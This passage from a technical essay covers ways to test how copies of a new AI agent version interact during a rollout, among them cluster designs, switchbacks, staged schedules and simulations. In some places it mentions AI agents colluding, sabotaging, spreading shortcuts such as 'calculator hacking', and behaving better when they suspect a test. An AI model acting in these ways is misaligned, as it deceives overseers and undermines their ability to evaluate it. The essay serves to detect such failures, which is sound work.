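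A developer can look for a more general sign without knowing the mechanism. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources (2026)* explains that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. If a fraction *a* of each deviation remains at the next measurement, random shocks with variance σ² produce fluctuations with variance σ²/(1 − *a*²). As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that variance roughly quadruples. Successive measurements also become more alike, so their autocorrelation rises.

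In the conformity example, recovery from a small disturbance takes about 1.4 times as long at p = 5% as it did before the rollout, and nearly three times as long at 8%, just before the threshold at 8.9%. *Human Values Matter* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated communities of AI agents. It reports autocorrelations of 0.985 and 0.958 for communities with different values, and interprets the higher figure as a sign that a community is closer to tipping.

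Such warning signs have a mixed record elsewhere. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that they gave beekeepers no usable warning of colony collapse. It also cites research on false alarms about sea ice, on critical slowing down before non-catastrophic changes, and on random transitions that gave no warning. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) cites work on the prosecutor's fallacy, which here means mistaking the chance that a warning sign precedes a collapse for the chance that a collapse follows a warning sign. If many harmless upgrades also make a fleet's averages fluctuate more, most alarms will be false.

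Rollouts are also too short to reveal some changes in convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated simple agents that followed the majority of their neighbours while a committed minority moved among them. In many settings, the minority's convention took over if the simulation ran long enough. A rollout stage that looks stable for a week may therefore be in the early part of a slow change.

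Slowing down is also easiest to measure when a system approaches its threshold gradually, but rollouts expand in steps. If a threshold is at 45% and the developer goes straight from 20% to 100%, the fleet spends no time just below the threshold, where the signs would be strongest.

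## Test designs that bring copies together sooner

If a developer upgrades a random 1% of its agents, two copies of the new version meet in only 0.01% of two-agent encounters. But the developer also chooses which agents to upgrade and for how long, and it can run copies together before release, when no customer depends on them. These choices can raise the share of encounters between new copies a hundredfold or more without a larger rollout.

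### Upgrading agents that deal with one another

The developer can upgrade whole clusters of agents that mostly deal with one another, such as all the agents working in one repository or trading in one regional market. If 80% of each agent's encounters are within its cluster, then in a 1% rollout, 0.8% of all two-agent encounters are between copies, 80 times the share under random assignment. With a million encounters a day, ruling out a fault that appears in 1 in 10,000 encounters between copies takes less than four days instead of 300. If 80% of three-agent encounters also stay within a cluster, about 0.8% of them involve only copies, instead of one in a million.

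This design sets r to 0.8 in the earlier assortment formula. Unlike delegation, a cluster built around a shared repository or market also brings together copies that work for different people.

To form clusters, the developer needs to know who deals with whom. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how two social networks form theirs. Meta runs algorithms that look for densely linked groups of users, then gives a feature to some groups and withholds it from others. A later version of LinkedIn's own clustering method made samples five times as large without making the clusters worse. Both methods need groups whose members have many links to each other and few to outsiders.

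An average of 80% of contacts inside the cluster can hide large differences between agents. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) separates a cluster's interior, whose members have all their contacts inside it, from its boundary. Only the interior closely resembles full deployment. If every agent has ten contacts, and each contact has a 20% chance of being outside the cluster, only 11% of agents (0.8 to the power of 10) are in the interior. If a few agents have all the outside contacts, most agents could be in the interior. The size of the interior hardly matters for detecting a fault between two copies, but it matters for detecting one that appears only when all of an agent's contacts run the new version.

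Clusters also give fewer independent observations than the number of encounters within them. If a 1% rollout covers ten clusters and none has a problem, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a problem that would affect more than about a quarter of clusters, however many encounters each cluster contained.

Clusters can, however, reveal some thresholds. In the earlier example of a shortcut that spreads between copies, each case causes 0.08 further cases in a random 1% rollout, so the shortcut dies out. Inside a fully upgraded cluster, each case at first causes about 6.4 further cases, and the shortcut would soon reach nearly every agent there.

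### A gradual rollout inside a few clusters

Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues combine clusters with a staged rollout. The developer picks some clusters of agents and rolls out the new version in stages only within them, until it reaches a fraction q of their agents. To upgrade 1% of the fleet with q = 50%, the developer picks clusters that contain 2% of all agents and upgrades a random half of each. A new-version agent then meets a copy in about 40% of its encounters, so about 0.4% of all two-agent encounters are between copies.

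That is half the share that upgrading entire clusters gives. But the developer sees old and new agents mixed in several proportions within the same clusters, and extrapolates to full deployment from a 50% mixture instead of a 1% one.

If the developer picks the 2% at random instead of by cluster, copies meet no more often than in an ordinary rollout, because most of the chosen agents' contacts are outside the chosen part. The design can still reduce forecast error by extrapolating over a shorter distance, but it leaves out most of the effects that cross the boundary. The gain depends on how many agents interact at once. With 10% of the fleet upgraded, raising q from 10% (an ordinary rollout) to 50% divides the extrapolation term in the paper's upper bound on the variance by 5 if at most two agents interact at once, and by 125 if up to three do. This fits the simulation results described earlier.

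Better clusters also reduced error in the simulations on the network of Amazon DVDs. In the earlier example with three-agent interactions, choosing products at random gave a mean squared error of 0.32. Clusters based on product features cut it to 0.22, and clusters based on the actual links between products cut it to 0.024, or a typical error of about 0.15. The best value of q was about 50% with the rougher feature-based clusters and 100% with the link-based ones, which means treating entire clusters.

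The link-based clusters severed only 7,670 links, compared with 41,243 for the feature-based ones, but they differed more from one another in how strongly their products responded. A fleet is likely to have the same trade-off. A bank's agents deal mostly with each other and do different work from a game studio's, so a developer that upgrades the bank's cluster learns mainly about banks. *Optimal Design under Interference, Homophily, and Robustness Trade-offs* (2026) looks for assignments between upgrading individuals and upgrading whole clusters. Its designs have a smaller worst-case error than either extreme over a wide range of conditions.

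### When contacts are spread over many clusters

Some agents have no natural cluster. A seller's agent, for example, may deal with buyers from everywhere. Karwa and colleagues show that if each cluster is treated with probability one half, an agent and its contacts spread over m clusters all get the treatment with probability (1/2)^m. At a 1% rollout the probability is 0.01^m, or one in a million for three clusters. Assigning treatment by cluster makes the exponent the number of clusters instead of the number of contacts, which helps only if the number of clusters is small.

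Their alternative starts from individual agents:

1. Every agent draws a random number. It becomes a focal agent if its number is the lowest among all agents within two steps of it, meaning its contacts and their contacts.
2. Two focal agents are therefore at least three steps apart, so they have no contacts in common.
3. For each focal agent, the experimenter flips a coin and gives that agent and all its contacts the same version, new or old.
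4. The experimenter compares new-version focal agents with old-version ones, giving more weight to those that were less likely to become focal.

This design uses a stricter version of what mathematicians call an independent set, a set of points with no links between them. If only direct contacts affect an agent, the comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the total effect.

If every agent has 20 contacts and agents rarely share contacts, each agent has 401 agents within two steps, counting itself, so one agent in 401 becomes focal and one in 802 is a focal agent surrounded by copies. If each agent instead got the new version independently with probability 50%, only about one in two million would run the new version and be surrounded by copies. Karwa and colleagues also flip coins for the remaining agents, but those agents' versions do not affect the focal ones. A developer could leave the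 remaining agents on the old version, and only 2.6% of its fleet would then run the new one.

The design also works at p = 1% if step 3 uses a lower chance of assigning the new version. About 0.1% of two-agent encounters are then between copies, which is ten times the share in a random rollout but only an eighth of the share with good clusters. Most new-version agents in this design are contacts of a focal agent, and nearly all their other encounters are with old agents. The developer therefore gets a few agents in the right surroundings, but not many encounters between copies.

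This design suits an effect that comes directly from an agent's contacts. It fails for effects that spread further, such as a shortcut passed from copy to copy, because the chain reaches old-version agents after one step. Very well-connected agents also limit how many agents can be focal. If one agent deals with half the fleet, any two agents in that half are within two steps of each other, so at most one of them can be focal. Karwa and colleagues note that clusters can give more precise estimates where the network has strong communities, so a developer should look at its contact records before choosing between the two designs.

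### The whole fleet for a short time

A developer can also switch every agent to the new version for a while and then switch back. Every encounter during that time is between copies of the new version, however many agents it involves. If these periods add up to 1% of the time, about 1% of all encounters are between new copies. That is 100 times the share in a 1% rollout for pairs and 10,000 times the share for groups of three. In a fleet with a million encounters of each size a day, 43 minutes on the new version without a fault would rule out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 for both pairs and groups of three.

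Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. Its main weakness is carryover, in which the version an agent ran earlier affects what happens later. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), Cochran first discussed the problem formally in 1939. As *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains, frequent switching spreads both versions over busy and quiet periods, but because of carryover, each slot has to last long enough for the previous version's effects to fade.

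Suppose those effects take ten minutes to fade. One per cent of a week is about 100 minutes. Splitting that time into ten slots of ten minutes would leave no usable data. A single slot of 100 minutes would leave 90 usable minutes and about 60,000 two-agent encounters, but anything unusual during that slot could explain the result. According to *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), switchback experiments can produce many observations from few independent assignments, so the number of observations is a poor guide to their statistical power.

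Ten minutes is probably too short for agents. An agent halfway through a task when the slot starts still has the old version's plans and notes, so the first encounters are between copies that carry that history. Some effects may not fade at all. In the earlier conformity example, the old-version agents kept their new opinion after a complete rollback, so every later slot would start from that changed fleet. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) studies a setting where an outcome can depend only on the current treatment and the one just before it. A lasting change of convention would break that assumption.

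Time slots also expose every customer to the new version. A fault that would cause 100 incidents a day at full deployment causes an average of one a day when slots take up 1% of the time, compared with one every 100 days in a random 1% rollout. If the incidents are scattered, using slots collects the same evidence faster. A collective failure is worse in a slot because if all the agents crowd onto one server, no old-version agents are left to use the other.

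Switching a few clusters at a time reduces this risk. Suppose these clusters contain a tenth of the agents and run the new version a tenth of the time, and 20% of their encounters are with agents outside the clusters. Then about 0.8% of all encounters are between copies, and nine tenths of the fleet never runs the new version. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* notes that practitioners usually group individuals so that the groups have negligible effects on each other.

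### Smaller steps late in the rollout

Under any design, the developer eventually has to upgrade everyone, and the last step is usually the largest. On LinkedIn's schedule, the last step multiplies encounters between two copies by 25, compared with 4 for the first step.

A developer can instead limit how much same-version encounters grow at each step of the rollout. Encounters among k copies grow in proportion to p^k, where p is the new version's share of the deployment, so a tenfold increase in encounters requires multiplying p by 10^(1/k). At one tenfold increase per step, going from 1% to 100% takes 2k steps.

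| Agents in the encounter | Factor per step | Rollout fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 | 1%, 3.2%, 10%, 32%, 100% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1%, 2.2%, 4.6%, 10%, 22%, 46%, 100% |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1%, 1.6%, 2.5%, 4%, 6.3%, 10%, 16%, 25%, 40%, 63%, 100% |

The schedule for pairs has one fewer stage before full deployment than LinkedIn's, and its largest jump is tenfold instead of 25-fold. It saves time early, when copies rarely meet, and adds a stage at 32%.

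The rule also limits how many incidents the fault can cause at the next stage. By the rule of three, a week without an incident means, with 95% confidence, that the fault causes at most 0.43 incidents a day at the current stage. If encounters among k copies then become ten times as common, the limit rises to 4.3 a day. In the earlier example of a three-copy fault and a jump from 10% to 100%, the limit was 430 a day.

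This schedule does not bring copies together any sooner at a given p, since their share is still p^k. It also depends on choosing k correctly. Under the schedule for pairs, a fault that needs five copies becomes about 316 times as common at each step. The schedule also offers little protection if behaviour changes at a threshold instead of following a power of p. In the earlier road experiment, journeys became slower between 50% and 75% AI agents, a range that the three-agent schedule skips by going from 46% to 100%.

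### Whole populations before release

Before release, a developer can test any mixture of agents, including one with only copies of the new model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting all the agents in a sandbox, set up as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds, because failures between agents often take time to develop. Anthropic's migration and game-building experiments were tests of this kind, with up to 80 agents.

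Larger populations quickly become expensive if a model has to make every decision. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* avoids this by asking a model for its strategy only once. The model describes in words how it would play a game, then turns the description into a program. The programs then play one another. For each of three games, the researchers instructed each of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write 512 group-minded and 512 selfish strategies. A developer can also read the programs before any agent acts on them.

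In one game, players harvest a shared stock that grows back, such as a forest. In each round, every player takes either a little or twice as much. If everyone takes the larger amount in the first round, the stock is gone for good. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture of instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only 50% of the possible welfare (on a scale from the worst total to the best), even when every strategy was supposed to put the group first. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every size. A test with four copies would have missed Gemini's problem.

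The researchers also simulated 512 users who chose a model and an instruction and tended to copy users who earned more. When agents played in groups of four, the population ended at 65%, 57% and 91% of the possible welfare in the three games. In groups of 64, the figures were 4%, 23% and 15%, because selfish instructions took over.

The study mixes instructions and models from different companies, but the method would also work for two versions of one model. A developer could draw some players from the old version's strategies and the rest from the new version's, varying the new version's share from 0% to 100%. This would give the whole curve F(p), including the interaction effect, without upgrading any customers.

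Unlike real agents, the players had only two possible actions, could not communicate or recognise one another, and kept the same program throughout a game. So they could not have colluded or negotiated truces as Anthropic's agents did. This method takes few resources and can find problems with incentives and group size, but if it finds no collusion or sabotage, that is not evidence that real agents will avoid them.

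### Predicting a population from one agent

A developer may not need to simulate the population if it can measure how one agent responds to others. Baumann and Starnini measured this response for the Mistral agents described earlier, which decided whether to share a political post. They told an agent that m of the k accounts it followed had shared the post, asked for a decision 200 times, and recorded the proportion of yes answers, f(m, k). They repeated this for every m at 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

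In the simulated networks, an agent decides again each time another contact shares the post. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if an agent with three contacts agrees to share a post 10% of the time after the first contact shares it, 20% after the second and 50% after the third, it shares the post 64% of the time overall. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a mean-field model of the network and compared its predictions with full simulations of 1,000 agents. The mean-field model closely predicted how far each post spread and how many agents had to share it at the start for it to reach most of the network. Once they had measured the probabilities, they could make predictions for other networks without querying the language model again.

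The number of contacts an agent had strongly affected whether it shared a post, even when the same fraction of them had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini used one average response for every agent, the predicted share of the population reached was wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average in networks with a few very well-connected agents. In those networks, the averaged response predicted that a post would spread widely from almost any starting number of sharers, whereas in the full simulations between 6% and 15% of agents had to share it first. Using the response from one large group for everyone generally did at least as badly, so a developer that tests an agent only in a big shared channel could badly misjudge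 what happens in small teams.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the close match is partly a result of their experiment's design. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurement captured everything that could affect a decision. The study used one model, one prompt and four posts. Agents at work also respond to what a message says, who sent it and what happened last week, and measuring the effect of each would take more queries.

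For a rollout, the developer would measure the old version and the new one separately, then calculate the result for any p. Baumann and Starnini say that a population of mixed models needs one response per model, but they did not test one. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, did test a mixture, using a simpler rule. Their agents answered mathematics questions or political statements, exchanged messages with friendly and unfriendly contacts, and could change their answers over eight rounds. The rule gives the probability that an agent picks the first of two answers as

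1/(1 + e^(−h)).

Here h is a weighted sum of the contacts' current answers, with one weight for friendly contacts and another for unfriendly ones, plus the agent's own leaning on the question. The researchers fitted the weights and leanings to observed changes of opinion.

For the mixture, they put 32 GPT-5.6-sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents in one community and tested the rule on questions it had not seen. They scored it so that changes of opinion counted as much as the far more common cases of no change, so guessing would score roughly 50%. The rule scored about 80% when it predicted one round ahead. When it predicted all the later rounds from only the opening opinions, it scored 70% on political statements and 67% on mathematics, and it worked about equally well for both models.

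So one simple rule can describe a mixed group. But this community was split evenly, and the test does not show that weights fitted at one mixture hold at another, which a forecast from a 1% rollout would require. El and colleagues also found that identical groups often ended differently when rerun. In most of their tests, the rule reproduced the frequency of each kind of outcome to within about three to five percentage points on average, but it did not reliably predict how a particular group would end. A developer should therefore use such a model to forecast a range of outcomes, and be wary of any single forecast.

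### Real users or the right mixture

Engineers may object that simulated agents have no real customers and nothing real to lose, and that even a cluster of real agents is much smaller than the fleet. The difference in size could make a test misleading. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models populations of agents that try to copy themselves, and finds a critical size below which a population shrinks and above which it grows. A laboratory that tests a population below that size would see it shrink and could wrongly conclude that a larger one would too. Conventions among agents can also depend on population size, as in the naming-game experiments.

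But an ordinary small rollout, which has real customers and real consequences, produces almost no encounters between copies. The table compares the methods when the new version has 1% of the fleet, or 1% of the time.

| Method | Two-agent encounters between copies | Real customers | Whole fleet on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollout | 0.01% | yes | no |
| Focal agents and their contacts | about 0.1% | yes | no |
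| Half of each chosen cluster | 0.4% | yes | no |
| Entire clusters | 0.8% | yes | no |
| Time slots | 1% | yes | yes, briefly |
| Simulated population | up to 100% | no | only if the simulation is that large |
| Prediction from one agent | any share, by calculation | no | by calculation |

Testing in time slots is the only method that combines real customers, the right mixture and the full size, but it is also the riskiest and the most affected by carryover. For most developers, testing on entire clusters is probably the best live test to try first.

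Simulations can also become more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted how often the new replies contained misbehaviour and compared this with live traffic after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in live use, which matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better.

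The method can make large errors. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers could reduce.

Replaying conversations answers much of the objection about real users, but it does not bring copies together. The new model writes one reply in a conversation that the old model shaped. Replaying an encounter between two agents this way would give the developer a new-version agent responding to an old-version one, and a small rollout already measures such mixed encounters well. To study copies, the developer would have to regenerate both sides for many turns, until little of the history came from the old version. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no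 meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments used conversations with people.

A small rollout can help a developer decide how far to trust its simulation. Even at p = 1%, a large fleet has enough mixed encounters to check within days whether the simulation predicts their outcomes correctly. If it gets them wrong, there is little reason to believe its predictions about interactions between copies. Accurate results would give those predictions more weight, but a simulation that matches every mixed encounter can still be wrong about copies that recognise one another or collude. The developer can test interactions between copies directly by fully upgrading a few clusters while the rest of the rollout is still at 1%.
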